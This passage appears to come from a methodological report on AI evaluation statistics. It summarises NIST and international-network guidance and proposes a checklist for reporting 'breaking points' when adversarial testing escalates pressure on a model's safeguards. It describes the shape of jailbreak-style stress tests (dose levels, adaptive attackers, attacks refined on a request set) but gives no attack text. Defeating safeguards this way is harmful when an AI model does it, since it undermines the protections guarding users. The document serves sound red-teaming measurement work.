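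The NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that separate the variation between questions from the inconsistency on each one. These models need more assumptions than a simple average, and NIST asks testers to disclose those assumptions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, 2025) addresses the related problem of putting an interval on a score that combines several tasks.

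The most detailed advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. In February it published a list of agreed practices and open questions, reported in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises testers to run several trials per item, report uncertainty and check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It also says that summary statistics are not enough on their own and that testers should keep complete logs.

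One of its rules is that testers who adjust their prompts should do so on one set of items and report results on another. This would prevent a common error in adversarial testing. An attack refined on the same 50 requests used for the final score will probably look stronger than it would on new ones.

The document explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of how likely models are to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. A tester who reports a breaking point therefore has to use guidance written mainly for tests of ability. Its rules on logs, judges and intervals are easy to apply to breaking points. But it has no rule for how to space pressure levels or how to treat conversations that never fail, and both choices can change a breaking point substantially.

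A reported breaking point must state:

- **The system:** the model version, provider, settings and active safeguards.
- **The failure:** the requests, the standard for failure, and the judge's error rates on each model.
- **The dose:** what the tester varied, the exact wording of each level, and the range and spacing of the levels.
- **The procedure:** whether each run started a fresh conversation, whether the attacker could adapt, and when the test stopped.
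- **The counts:** the runs and failures at each level, including runs that never failed.
- **The threshold:** the failure probability that counts as breaking, such as 5% or 50%.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval, and whether it covers only the tested requests or similar ones too.
- **The curve:** the formula, and any estimates that lie outside the tested range.
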